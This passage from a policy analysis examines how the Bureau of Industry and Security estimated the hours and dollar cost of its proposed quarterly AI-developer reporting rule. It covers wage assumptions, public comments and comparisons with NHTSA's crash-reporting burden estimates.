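The sum over all the types is the value of the burden hours. Agencies separately report outside costs, such as law firm fees and software.

OIRA's guide recommends starting with official wage data. The latest annual release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), covers about 830 occupations as of May 2025. The table below uses median wages from that release, plus a lawyer's wage from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to value 100 hours of work on an AI report. The division of hours among occupations is invented, and the loading factor is two.

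| Worker | Hours | Median hourly wage | Loaded wage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 35 | $65.38 | $130.76 | $4,580 |
| Information security analysts | 25 | $62.11 | $124.22 | $3,110 |
| Computer research scientists | 15 | $67.45 | $134.90 | $2,020 |
| Lawyers | 20 | $74.58 | $149.16 | $2,980 |
| Chief executives | 5 | $102.88 | $205.76 | $1,030 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **$137 on average** | **$13,720** |

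Apart from the executives' pay, these wages are close together. Moving ten hours from the developers to the lawyers would raise the total by only $184, so an agency that uses national wage data doesn't need an exact division of labor. The loading factor affects the total much more, and agencies use different ones.

The lowest defensible factor adds only benefits to wages. Private employers spent an average of $32.82 an hour on wages and $14.07 on benefits in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Dividing the total by wages gives a factor of about 1.43.

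The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adds 20% overhead on top of wages and benefits. In its *Attachment F. Industry Wage Rates (2022$)*, benefits and overhead raise a manager's wage of $54.29 to $94.74, a factor of about 1.75, and a professional's wage of $46.01 to $83.14, a factor of about 1.81.

HHS doubles the wage to cover taxes, benefits and indirect costs such as rent, utilities, office supplies and administrative oversight. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives this as the default for analysts who have no data on the particular industry or program, and uses the lawyer in the table as the example.

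At the table's average wage of about $69, adding only benefits would give an hourly cost of $98, applying the EPA's factor for professionals would give $124, and doubling the wage would give $137. The highest figure is 40% above the lowest for the same work.

The round factor of two reflects how little anyone knows about overhead. HHS's guidelines, as quoted by ThinkAdvisor (2017), warn that overhead varies greatly with industry and firm size and that no national data on it are readily available. The EPA drew on HHS documents for its *Handbook on Valuing Changes in Time Use Induced by Regulatory Requirements*, the source of its 20% rate, but arrived at a lower factor.

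Doubling the wage probably overstates the cost of a small one-off task. A company doesn't rent more office space because an engineer spends 14 hours on a report. But if a permanent reporting duty leads it to hire a compliance manager, it needs another desk and someone to supervise the new hire. Quarterly AI reports are closer to the second case, at least for a developer that has to answer in full every time.

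### How BIS valued companies' time

BIS used neither occupational wages nor a loading factor in its 2022 supporting statement for the generic clearance. It assumed that an hour of a company's time cost about as much as an hour of a federal employee's time, and chose the pay of an employee at grade GS-13, step 1, which was $51.18. This is a professional grade that then paid about $106,000 a year. The calculation was:

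28,000 surveys × 75% response rate = 21,000 responses

21,000 responses × 11 hours = 231,000 hours

231,000 hours × $51.18 = $11,822,580

The Bureau of Industry and Security did add 20% for overhead when it calculated what its own employees would cost the government. Doing the same for the companies would have raised their total to about $14.2 million, and HHS's method would have raised it to $23.6 million.

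The federal wage of $51.18 an hour is a reasonable proxy for many of the companies BIS usually surveys. It is higher than the $46.89 an hour that private employers spent on wages and benefits combined in 2026, so it might even be too high for a parts supplier whose office manager fills in the spreadsheet. Using it also spares BIS from working out who answers at each of 28,000 companies.

It suits AI developers badly. The people who could explain a training run or how model weights are protected work in occupations with national median wages above $62 an hour, before benefits. Leading developers pay far more than the national median, and their lawyers would do a large part of the work. BIS had at most 15 companies to consider, so it could also have asked them who would do the work.

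BIS describes its surveys as mandatory, but its dollar figure assumes that a quarter of companies won't answer. This may be a realistic forecast, since some of the 28,000 companies on the mailing list will have closed, left the industry or ignored the letter, and companies that don't answer spend little time on the survey. But the 308,000 burden hours BIS reported in the same answer assume that every company responds. If the dollar figure had also assumed full compliance, the cost would have been $15,763,440.

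A 75% response rate for the AI rule would mean that about four of 15 well-known technology companies ignore a federal legal duty every quarter. It would also reduce the cost of the 5,000 hours from $255,900 to about $192,000. An estimate for a mandatory rule should assume that everyone complies, because its purpose is to measure the cost of following the rule, which doesn't fall when some companies break it.

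### The dollar estimate BIS did not give

The next table values the AI reports under four assumptions. It divides each total by 15 companies, the top of BIS's range.

| Assumption | Hours a year | Rate per hour | Total a year | Each of 15 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's federal wage from 2022 | 5,000 | $51.18 | $255,900 | About $17,000 |
| National wages, doubled | 5,000 | $137 | $685,000 | About $46,000 |
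| Illustrative rate for AI developers | 5,000 | $300 | $1.5 million | $100,000 |
| The same rate and ten times the hours | 50,000 | $300 | $15 million | $1 million |

The $300 rate is a guess, but pay at AI companies makes it plausible. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 employees, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported by Fortune (2026). Over a standard work year of 2,080 hours, that is about $720 an hour, not counting salary. By contrast, the national median annual wage for computer and information research scientists was $140,910 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

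Official wage data can't show pay like this. The country has nearly 1.7 million software developers, so a few thousand people at the top AI companies barely affect the average and affect the median even less. The wage survey also leaves out some bonuses, and its list of what counts as wages doesn't mention stock. An agency could use the Bureau's figures for particular cities or industries, which would help with salaries but not stock.

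Whether a burden estimate should include stock is debatable. OIRA's guide calls for wages that reflect "the full cost of labor," and on that wording stock should count. One objection is that companies grant stock partly to keep people from leaving, and its value depends more on the share price than on what an employee did in a given hour. Another is that an engineer doesn't get more stock for spending a day on a federal report, but the same is true of salary, which every agency counts.

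Most people who work on a report would earn less than OpenAI's average, and a company that mainly rents out computers may pay its staff much less. If employees who each receive $720 an hour in stock do a quarter of the work, and everyone else costs $149 an hour, like HHS's lawyer, the average is about $292. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rate for reactor license amendments in 2018 was $263, so $300 would be high for a federal burden estimate but not unheard of.

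The last row is more a stress test than a forecast. It works out to 3,333 hours a year per company, well above the illustrative task list's high-end estimate of 2,000 hours for the first year. If the 5,000 hours were split among five companies instead of 15, each company's cost in the first three rows would triple.

None of the rows includes outside costs. In 2022 BIS entered "Not applicable" for these, in effect assuming that none of the 28,000 companies would pay a lawyer, an accountant or a software supplier in order to answer. That is a fair simplification for a questionnaire about employment and suppliers, but an AI developer would be much more likely to hire outside lawyers and might need a secure system for storing and sending its answers.

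Suppose each of the 15 companies paid a law firm $50,000 a year to check its reports, and $90,000 once for a secure system that lasted three years. Outside costs would average $80,000 a year per company, or $1.2 million a year for all 15, more than four times the value of the 5,000 hours at $51.18 an hour. An estimate that counted only those hours would miss most of the cost, even if the hours were right.

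At the federal wage, the AI reports would have added about 2% to the clearance's $11.8 million, which fits BIS's view that its cost estimate didn't need to change. At $300 an hour, they would have added almost 13%. In the last row, the cost to 15 companies would be more than BIS had calculated for all 21,000 ordinary responses.

### Training runs and the threshold for a major rule

These sums are small compared with what the companies spend on computing. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive training run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. For a run that cost $300 million, the $100,000 in the third row would be about 0.03% of the cost, and the $1 million in the fourth row about 0.3%.

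A single run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. Spending has grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $75,000 a minute. At that rate, $17,000 is about 14 seconds of spending, $100,000 is 80 seconds, and $1 million is 13 minutes.

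These comparisons are good evidence that a leading developer could afford to report. They don't show whether the reports would be worth their cost, because a useless report is a waste however rich the company is. They also compare staff time with a budget made up mostly of chips and buildings, though Epoch AI found in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing the frontier models it studied. At a company with 4,000 employees, 333 hours is about 0.004% of yearly working hours, but it would be a far higher share of the hours of the small team that understands a particular training run.

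The table's costs can also be compared with the $100 million yearly effect on the economy that has long marked a rule as "major" and subject to closer scrutiny. A separate threshold, for rules that impose costs on the private sector or on state, local and tribal governments, began at $100 million in 1995 and has risen with inflation to about $193 million, by Kearsley's calculation. Even the table's last row reaches only 15% of the lower threshold, so every row falls well below both.

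At $300 an hour, the labor cost of the AI reports would reach $100 million only if companies spent about 333,000 hours a year on them, the equivalent of around 11 people working full time at each of 15 companies. At $51.18 an hour, reaching $100 million would take more than 60 full-time people at each company.

BIS noted in the Federal Register that the proposal was nevertheless a "significant regulatory action" under Executive Order 12866. A rule can qualify by raising new legal or policy issues, regardless of its cost, and a permanent reporting requirement for AI developers under a Korean War-era law plausibly did.

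### Pay or the worth of the work given up

All the rates so far are based on what the employer pays for an hour. In principle, the cost of an hour is its opportunity cost, the value of what the person would otherwise have done. HHS applies this idea directly to unpaid time, valuing an hour spent on a benefits form at $20.27, the median after-tax wage, as a measure of the leisure given up.

Agencies use pay to estimate the value of paid time. A company that can hire lawyers at $149 an hour will keep hiring until another hour of legal work is worth about $149 to it. If a report takes 20 hours of a lawyer's time, the company can replace those hours at the same rate and lose only what it pays for them. This method works well for the tasks agencies most often need to value. HHS-commissioned research on valuing time concentrated on employees who draft reports and fill in forms at work.

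The argument is weaker for a few senior AI researchers. Few people can diagnose a failing training run, and a company that loses one to paperwork for a week can't hire a temporary replacement. Each researcher may also direct experiments on a very large number of chips, so an hour of bad decisions, or none, wastes much more than the researcher's pay.

Revenue per employee gives a crude sense of how large the difference could be. In May 2026 it was roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, or about $6,700 and $3,100 per working hour. At Anthropic's rate, a total of 5,000 reporting hours across all 15 companies would cost about $34 million. Ten times the hours would cost about $337 million, more than both thresholds above. How an agency values time could therefore determine whether a long reporting requirement looks like a major rule.

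But revenue per employee is much too high for this purpose. It includes everything that the company's chips, existing models and brand help to earn, and it doesn't subtract the cost of running the models for customers. It is also an average. Anthropic would not lose $6,700 in sales if one lawyer spent an hour on a form, and it probably wouldn't if one researcher did, since most research can wait an hour.

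It is more reasonable to apply a higher value only to the scarce staff. In the earlier example, people with $720 an hour in stock did a quarter of the 5,000 hours and everyone else cost $149 an hour, for a total of about $1.46 million. If the work that the first group gave up was worth three times their stock pay, the total would be about $3.26 million, or $218,000 for each company. The multiple of three is arbitrary, but a large premium on a quarter of the hours a little more than doubles the total, a smaller change than replacing the federal wage with a realistic one.

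Using opportunity cost to value AI researchers' time has two complications. If a researcher's absence delays a model, the opportunity cost includes the company's losses from the delay. Burden estimates normally leave out such losses, so an agency that included them would be counting a kind of harm that it ignores for other industries. The work's value to the company may also differ from its value to the public. Someone who thinks AI development is moving dangerously fast would not count a slightly later model as a loss. But the people who explain red-team results and security measures are largely safety researchers and security engineers, and describing tests takes time away from testing. Their pay may far understate the public value of that work, even if it matches the value to their employer.

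Pay is probably still the better basis for the main estimate. An agency can check it without guessing what a researcher would have discovered. It is also harder to manipulate, since a company that opposes a rule could claim almost any value for the research it gave up. But the agency could list the hours of scarce technical staff separately, so readers could apply their own value to them. Listing them separately would also give BIS a reason to write questions that lawyers and compliance staff could answer from existing documents.

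## What public comments said about the BIS figure

BIS had received only 50 comments on its proposal by the October 11, 2024 deadline, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's note *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. Three trade associations objected that 5,000 hours a year was too low, and several supporters of the rule thought the burden would be light, but none of them gave a number of their own. The two sides mostly made different claims, and both could have been right.

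### The case that 5,000 hours was too low

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, gave the most detail. It surveyed its members and concluded that the estimate "understates the burden" of preparing quarterly reports. It said companies would need to coordinate the teams that manage computing infrastructure, build models, and evaluate and red-team them, as well as business teams that forecast customer demand for computing power and lawyers to support all the others.

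The forecasting teams are a useful addition because an agency could easily overlook them. BIS wanted companies to report clusters they planned to acquire within six months, and a cloud company's plans depend on expected demand. People who have never worked on an AI model might therefore have to help with the report.

But the Chamber didn't give hours for any of these teams. It also didn't disclose how many members answered its survey, what it asked them, or whether any of them exceeded the reporting thresholds. BIS thought at most 15 companies exceeded them, so most of the Chamber's members would never have had to file a report.

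CCIA, which represents technology companies, wrote that BIS's figure "vastly underestimates" the time and resources involved, citing "industry experience" and the complexity of the information. SIIA, which represents software and information companies, also cited its members' experience and called quarterly reporting "considerably more time-intensive than estimated."

These three pieces of evidence are probably not independent. The Chamber and SIIA make nearly the same argument in the same order, and both ask whether a company must keep reporting on a cluster it has already reported. They may have consulted some of the same companies.

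SIIA or its members had almost certainly seen the questionnaire for BIS's January 2024 survey. SIIA's comment discusses particular questions that BIS had apparently asked, including questions about general performance benchmarks, the role of outside evaluators, and whether a company would "pause" development or deployment. SIIA objected that outside evaluators can rarely decide whether a model is suitable for release, and that a company's choice of safety measures often matters more than whether it pauses. Any members that had answered the survey could have counted, or at least estimated, the hours they spent.

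### Why the associations needed a count of companies

All three associations compared their members' experience with an average of 333 hours per company, which assumes 15 companies. This is the lowest average consistent with BIS's total, because 15 was the top of BIS's range, but the Chamber described it as the maximum that BIS expected a company to spend.

This makes the objection much weaker. If every company covered by the rule needed 900 hours a year, each could truthfully say that 333 hours was far too low. But five companies would spend only 4,500 hours in total, so BIS's total estimate would be slightly too high. Fifteen companies would spend 13,500 hours, and the associations would be right.

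To show that 5,000 was wrong, the associations needed both the hours per company and the number of companies. They used BIS's number of companies and described the hours without giving a figure. BIS deserves much of the blame, since it had published only a total.

### The case that the burden was light

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the rule. The summary of its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes compliance costs as minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running computing clusters.

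The argument that reporting costs little compared with training a large model is strong, and it holds even if BIS's estimate was far too low. Ten times the estimated hours, at a high wage, would still cost a company well under 1% of the price of a large training run. But this doesn't show that 5,000 hours was accurate, because an estimate can be wrong even when the cost is comparatively small.

The mistake would matter even if every company could easily afford the reporting, because BIS had to decide how often to ask for reports and which questions to include. Whether a question is worth adding depends on how much work it causes and how useful the answer is, not on how much the company spends on chips.

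Other supporters pointed to the small number of companies involved. Encode Justice, a youth organization that campaigns on AI, calls the rule a "narrow, non-burdensome" way to increase transparency without covering small entities in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes the requirements as "thoughtfully limited in scope" and likely to affect few organizations, if any, at the time. Both groups had good reason to expect a low total burden, but not necessarily a low burden for each company.

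Bullock's remark about an email or two appeared in a blog post, not in a comment to BIS. It fits the notices but not the answers to BIS's questions.

Two other critics used the word "burden" without disputing the estimate. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called the requirements burdensome but mainly objected to the use of the Defense Production Act. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* that the rule could place a disproportionate burden on open-source projects, in which it is often unclear who owns or possesses a model.

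The Center for Data Innovation's worry seems overstated for informal groups of volunteers, which are very unlikely to have the computing power for a reportable training run. It is more reasonable for a large company that publishes its model weights, because the company could only answer a question about who possesses them by saying that anyone who has downloaded them does. BIS could have fixed this problem by adding a sentence to the instructions.

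The Center for Data Innovation also wanted BIS to base its thresholds on a model's performance instead of the computing power used to train it. That might identify risky models better, but it could increase the burden. A company can calculate in advance how much computing power a training run will use, but it would have to test a model to measure its performance. Some companies would do that testing and find they had nothing to report.

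### How far to trust either side

Companies that would have to report benefit from a high burden estimate because it helps them argue for a smaller rule. Each of the three associations criticized the 5,000-hour estimate and then asked for less frequent reports. Supporters of the rule have the opposite incentive, since a rule is easier to defend if it takes little work.

These incentives are a reason to ask for evidence rather than dismiss the claims. The associations' claims about the hours deserve somewhat more weight than the supporters', because the associations' members would do the work and some had probably answered the January survey. Their claims would deserve much more weight if they had given figures that BIS could check. BIS could ask a company that claims 900 hours what its staff would do in that time, but "vastly" could mean twice as many hours or 20 times as many.

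According to Bullock's summary of the comments from individual developers, Anthropic made only four requests: twice-yearly reports, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions, and secure handling of the answers. Anthropic apparently did not comment on the estimated hours, although it was one of the companies most likely to do the reporting. This is only weak evidence that the estimate was tolerable, because a company can think a figure is wrong and still prefer to use its comment to address the schedule.

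### Estimating hours for unknown questions

The Chamber complained that the proposal lacked the detail companies needed to comply, which is hard to reconcile with the Chamber's confidence that the estimate was too low. Without seeing BIS's questions, a company could estimate the burden only by assuming they would resemble those in the January survey or by guessing from the list of topics.

The Center for AI Policy was in a similar position, since it also asked BIS to clarify what information companies would have to provide. Its conclusion is easier to defend, because reporting could take several times as long as expected and still cost little compared with training a model. The associations' case would have been stronger if they had argued that BIS had shown no basis for its estimate, whether it was too high or too low.

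Commenters who disagreed about the burden largely agreed that BIS should get outside help in deciding what to ask companies. CCIA wanted BIS to develop a standard questionnaire through open consultation, and to consult again before revising it. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, according to Bullock. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, recommends in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that companies, outside experts and others work together to develop and refine reporting standards.

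A standard questionnaire would reduce the work in later quarters, because a company could update its previous answers instead of starting again. BIS could also estimate the hours needed for each question and see which questions take many hours. SIIA argued that shorter questionnaires would help BIS too, since a very large number of answers could make the important information harder to find.

Fixed questions, however, become outdated. Encode Justice praised the proposal because BIS could change the questions as the technology changed. Even SIIA expected BIS to revise its questions about benchmarks and dangerous capabilities, because companies can game benchmarks and the science of testing was still at an early stage. Each revision would make companies repeat some of the set-up work they did for the first report. BIS could have limited this by revising the questions in only one quarter each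 year.

### What less frequent reports would save

The Chamber asked for annual reports, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted annual or twice-yearly ones. The Center for AI Policy supported the quarterly schedule.

Annual reporting would not cut the work by three-quarters, because some of the hours depend on what happened during the year and not on the number of reports. If a developer tests three models, it has three sets of results to explain whether it explains them in one report or four. Other hours recur with every report, such as those for assigning the questions, checking the answers against earlier ones, and getting a senior executive's approval. The total is roughly:

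yearly hours = (reports per year × fixed hours per report) + hours that depend on the year's events

The table below applies this formula to a company that spends 333 hours a year on quarterly reports. The split between the two kinds of hours is invented.

| Fixed hours per report | Hours that depend on events | Monthly reports | Quarterly reports | Twice-yearly reports | Annual reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
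| 20 | 253 | 493 | 333 | 293 | 273 |
| 45 | 153 | 693 | 333 | 243 | 198 |
| 70 | 53 | 893 | 333 | 193 | 123 |

Switching from quarterly to annual reports saves 18% of the hours in the first row and 63% in the last. The Chamber's list of teams is some evidence for the lower rows, because coordinating engineers, forecasters and lawyers takes time even in a quarter with little to report. The true savings might be smaller than those in the table, since annual reporting requires people to reconstruct events from many months earlier.

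Based on the illustrative task list for a frontier developer, cutting four full sets of answers a year to one would save 210 to 1,230 hours. The draft regulation could instead have kept the quarterly schedule but replaced three of the full sets with short updates, which would save 180 to 1,110 hours, or almost nine-tenths as much.

CCIA wanted companies with no new developments to be able to affirm that their reported activities were continuing, instead of reporting in detail again. Adding this option to the draft regulation would have helped cluster owners most. Developers nearly always have something new to report, so they would have benefited more from a clear rule that later answers need only cover changes.

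Annual reports would also have left a gap, because a notice sent on January 15 would cover plans only through July 15. If a developer decided in June to conduct a training run from August to November, BIS would first learn of the run the following January, after it had finished.

Twice-yearly notices fit the six-month period much better, although BIS could still miss a plan that a company made and carried out between notices. Anthropic's request therefore seems easier to accept than the Chamber's. BIS could have kept annual notices and required companies to forecast 12 months ahead, but those forecasts would be less reliable. MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned with catastrophic AI risks, suggested that BIS monitor how accurately companies predicted their plans even six months ahead.

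CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions. More time doesn't reduce the hours of work, but it lets a company fit them around other tasks and depend less on a few busy experts. A 60-day deadline would be awkward under a quarterly schedule, though. If BIS sent questions on April 25, the answers would be due on June 24. If BIS found an answer incomplete on July 3, the correction would be due on July 17, two days after the next quarterly notice. Anthropic and CCIA were therefore sensible to ask for both fewer reports and more time.

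### Requests that would have added hours

Several supporters wanted BIS to ask for much more than it had proposed. Some worried that a quarterly schedule was too slow. Encode Justice cited news reports that a leading developer had given its safety staff only nine days to test a new model before release. Under the proposed schedule, BIS might not have heard about this for two and a half months. Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to request information within two weeks before or after a large training run, and in the two weeks before a public release.

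MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) recommends additional reports about significant unexpected developments, and a regular schedule based on how long large training runs usually last. In its full comment, MIRI expected that BIS might later need notices more often than quarterly. If BIS required monthly reports, the company in the table above would spend 493 to 893 hours a year instead of 333. IAPS also wanted BIS to be able to request reports outside the schedule, in case of a sudden breakthrough.

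Two groups proposed reporting deadlines. Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) would give companies one week to report unforeseen dangerous capabilities. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed five days for major improvements with imminent implications for national defense. BIS would have had to justify either deadline because both are shorter than OMB's usual 30-day minimum for written answers.

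The hours for such reports are very hard to estimate because nobody knows how many surprises a developer will have in a year. A company would also have to spend time every year deciding whether each odd result was unexpected or serious enough to report, even if it reported nothing. But early warning could be worth the extra work, since a report that arrives after a model's release can't help anyone decide whether to delay it.

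Supporters also wanted BIS to ask about more subjects:

| Group | What BIS would collect | Main sources of extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Raw red-team data, including outliers, and anonymous profiles of the testers | Removing trade secrets, and asking testers about their experience and conflicts of interest |
| METR | Up to 16 measures in seven areas, including biology, cyberattacks and model security | Running any tests that the company has not already run |
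| Palisade Research | Quarterly staff interviews, forecasts of dangerous capabilities, and a summary for non-experts | Preparing staff for interviews and agreeing on the forecasts |
| MIRI | The location, use and security of clusters, and emergency plans for clusters and AI development | Describing the plans, and writing them if none exist |

The Future of Life Institute wanted raw data because an average can hide the most dangerous results. In its example, a model improves 100 biologists' ability to make a biological weapon by an average of 10%, but ten of them improve by 20%. Sending raw data could take less time than writing a good summary. Most of the extra work would probably be checking the files before the company sent them.

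The items on METR's list range from very quick to very slow. A developer that has already run a multiple-choice biology test can report its score in minutes, but a study comparing how well people plan a biological attack with and without an AI model requires participants, experts to judge their plans, and careful security. METR's proposed wording for the regulation covers results of tests "that the company has conducted," so companies would not have to run new ones. If BIS had turned the list into a standard questionnaire, however, some companies might have run the missing tests to avoid leaving an answer blank.

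One item on the list is a survey of how much a company's employees expect AI progress to speed up. At ten minutes each, surveying 4,000 employees would take 667 hours, twice the 333 hours that the associations thought BIS allowed for the whole year. METR didn't ask companies to survey everyone, and surveying a sample of researchers would take far less time, but the instructions would have to make clear that a sample is enough.

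The time needed for the interviews Palisade requested would be easier to estimate. If BIS interviewed five employees at each company every quarter, and each employee spent three hours on each interview, including preparation, the interviews would take 60 hours a year per company, or 900 hours for 15 companies. That would increase BIS's total by 18%, not counting the time of any lawyers who attended.

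The Future of Life Institute proposed a registry of large groups of advanced chips, with reports from chipmakers on large sales and identity checks on major customers of cloud companies. This would also have increased the number of respondents, since it could have covered companies that never train a model or own a cluster above the thresholds. If BIS had adopted the proposal, it would have had to revise its burden estimate, which was based on 15 companies.

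Some groups praised the proposed rule as limited or easy to comply with while asking BIS to expand it. These positions can be consistent if the groups thought the companies could handle either version. But their description of the burden as light would not apply to the larger rule they wanted.

### What a usable comment on burden would contain

The best evidence available to commenters was the time that companies had spent on the January 2024 survey. A developer could have listed its tasks, the staff involved and the hours, then estimated how much of the work would recur each quarter. The numbers in this example are invented:

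| Task | Staff | Hours for the January survey | Hours for each later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the size of training runs | 2 training engineers | 45 | 10 |
| Describe security | 3 security engineers | 90 | 25 |
| Select and explain test results | 4 safety researchers | 60 | 50 |
| Forecast new clusters | 2 capacity planners | 20 | 10 |
| Review and approve the answers | 2 lawyers and 1 executive | 55 | 35 |
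| **Total** | **14 people** | **270** | **130** |

BIS could have used such a table to check its estimate. This company would spend 520 hours on four later quarters, well above 333. If ten companies had the same experience, the total would be 5,200 hours, close to BIS's estimate, but with 15 companies it would be 7,800, far above it. A company reporting for the first time would spend about 660 hours in its first year because it would also have to do the set-up work.

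The table would also show BIS where it could save time. Writing the security description takes much less time after the first report, but explaining test results takes almost as long every quarter. BIS could therefore save more hours by accepting existing test reports than by simplifying the security questions.

The comment should also identify which hours the company would have spent even without the survey, such as those for test reports it was already writing for its own use. It should list payments to outside lawyers separately and identify which parts of the draft rule would require more work than the January survey. If the company assumes that BIS will want a full set of answers every quarter, the comment should say so, so that BIS can correct the assumption if it is wrong instead of rejecting the whole estimate.

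Under BIS's Federal Register notice, any company that thought these details too sensitive to publish could have submitted a confidential version of its comment alongside a public one. A trade association could also have combined its members' answers and published only the range, the median and the number of companies that responded. The Chamber had already surveyed its members, so it would have needed to add only a few questions.

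## Burden estimates in other federal rules that reach AI developers

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and has had to compare its burden estimates with real filings. It has made three estimates: 12,539 hours a year before any company had filed, 31,319 after five months of filings, and 19,208 after almost five years. BIS had no filings to compare with its estimate of 5,000 hours, because the AI reporting rule did not take effect.

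NHTSA's order covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving, at least under certain conditions, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed at the same time but require a human driver to stay fully engaged. A company must report a serious crash, such as one in which someone died or an airbag deployed, if either kind of system was on at impact or in the 30 seconds before. For vehicles with automated driving systems, the company must also report many minor crashes.

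The order binds only the companies NHTSA names in it, which numbered 106 in May 2026. NHTSA can therefore count its respondents, whereas BIS had to guess how many companies exceeded its computing thresholds.

| | NHTSA, June 2021 | NHTSA, December 2021 | NHTSA, May 2026 | BIS, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 110 | 110 | 110 | Not stated with the estimate; 0 to 15 elsewhere in the proposal |
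| Responses a year | 8,245 | 2,631 | 9,574 | Not stated |
| Hours per report | 15 minutes to 2 hours | 15 minutes to 20 hours | 2 hours | Not stated |
| Total hours a year | 12,539 | 31,319 | 19,208 | 5,000 |
| Average per respondent | 114 hours | 285 hours | 175 hours | 333 hours, if 15 companies |
| Labor cost per hour | $93.21 | About $105 on average | $126.29 on average | Not stated |
| Total labor cost | $1.17 million | $3.29 million | $2.43 million | Not stated |
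| One-time set-up hours | 970 | 100 | 2 | Not separated |
| Breakdown | 7 components | 13 components, each split by job | 7 components, split by job | None |
| Effect of comments | None yet | Large increase in hours per report | None | No final estimate |

### An estimate with almost no data

NHTSA sent its first request to OMB on June 29, 2021. OMB approved it for six months the next day under the emergency procedure, and the public had no chance to comment beforehand. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* for that request is a good example of how an agency can estimate the burden of a new report when it has almost no relevant data.

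NHTSA based its estimate of self-driving crashes on the 105 that companies had reported to California in 2019. It assumed that about half of US testing took place there, so it expected about 200 crashes a year nationwide. For driver-assistance systems, it expected 3,400, which it called a high-end figure. It allowed two hours for a first report and one hour for an update ten days later, without explaining either number. It valued every hour at the average pay of an engineering manager in car manufacturing, plus benefits.

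NHTSA estimated that set-up would take 970 hours. It expected 20 makers of driver-assistance systems to spend 40 hours each on training, and 85 companies to spend two hours each opening an online account. It allowed no training time for self-driving companies, reasoning that they already monitored all their crashes. This is a reasonable use of the exclusion for customary work, because a company testing a small fleet of self-driving cars would want to know about every collision anyway.

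Some of NHTSA's burden estimates turned out to be badly wrong. But the agency had published each one separately, so a carmaker that thought two hours was too short for a crash report could propose a different number.

### How comments raised the hours

NHTSA asked for comments in September 2021 and received 14. By December it also had five months of real reports, which showed that driver-assistance crashes were much rarer than it had expected, so it cut its forecast from 3,400 a year to 1,000. Commenters, however, estimated that each report would take far longer than NHTSA had assumed.

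The most influential comment came from a carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. Auto Innovators (2021) addressed each of NHTSA's sources of burden and added others the agency had left out. It estimated that a first report took eight hours instead of two and an update 20 hours instead of one. The Self-Driving Coalition, which represented developers of self-driving cars, estimated 5 to 12 hours for a first report and 3 to 24 hours for an update.

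NHTSA (2021) adopted most of these figures. It suspected they were at the high end of the true range but called them "the best data currently available." The estimated total rose to two and a half times the June figure, even though NHTSA now expected fewer reports.

Most of the new total depended on an estimate of 20 hours per report for one group of crashes. NHTSA had decided to give companies five days instead of one to report crashes that set off an airbag or required a tow truck but hurt nobody. It expected 920 such reports a year from driver-assistance companies, which at 20 hours each made 18,400 hours, or 59% of the total. But the association had given the 20-hour figure for a different filing, the ten-day update. NHTSA reasoned that a company would have more information to review after five days than after one, so the longer figure was the better match. That is plausible, but it is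 weak support for more than half of the estimate.

NHTSA also broke down the 20 hours by job. Engineers would spend seven hours on each report, an engineering manager six, a lawyer six and a computer systems manager one, at a total cost of about $2,104. Six hours of legal work seems like a lot for a crash in which nobody was hurt, and a reader can dispute that figure without disputing the others.

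The agency did reject one of the association's figures. Companies with no new crashes or updates had to file a form every month confirming this. In June NHTSA had allowed self-driving companies 15 minutes for this form and makers of driver-assistance systems two hours, which included checking for reportable crashes. The association put it at 20 hours. NHTSA instead cut the form to 15 minutes for every company, but accepted that carmakers spent extra time searching for crashes they might have to report. It created a new category for this screening and moved the 20 hours there:

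20 hours × 12 months × 20 companies = 4,800 hours a year

The quarterly emails that BIS wanted from companies with nothing more to report would have involved similar hidden work. Writing one takes minutes, but first someone has to ask every relevant team about its current and planned activities.

The association also told NHTSA that companies had spent money on hardware and software to track crashes. It did not give an amount, and NHTSA left its estimate of non-labor costs at zero, although it used most of the hours that the association had quantified. The trade associations that called BIS's 5,000-hour estimate too low described the burden without giving numbers, so an agency that treated comments as NHTSA did would probably have left that estimate unchanged.

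The December estimate averaged 285 hours for each of the 110 companies, but the 20 with driver-assistance systems averaged about 1,290 hours and the other 90 about 60. NHTSA had thus accepted that crash forms could take a carmaker almost four times as long as the 333 hours a year that BIS's figure implies for each of 15 companies. However, the carmaker would complete dozens of reports in that time, while the AI company would complete only a few long ones.

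### The return to two hours

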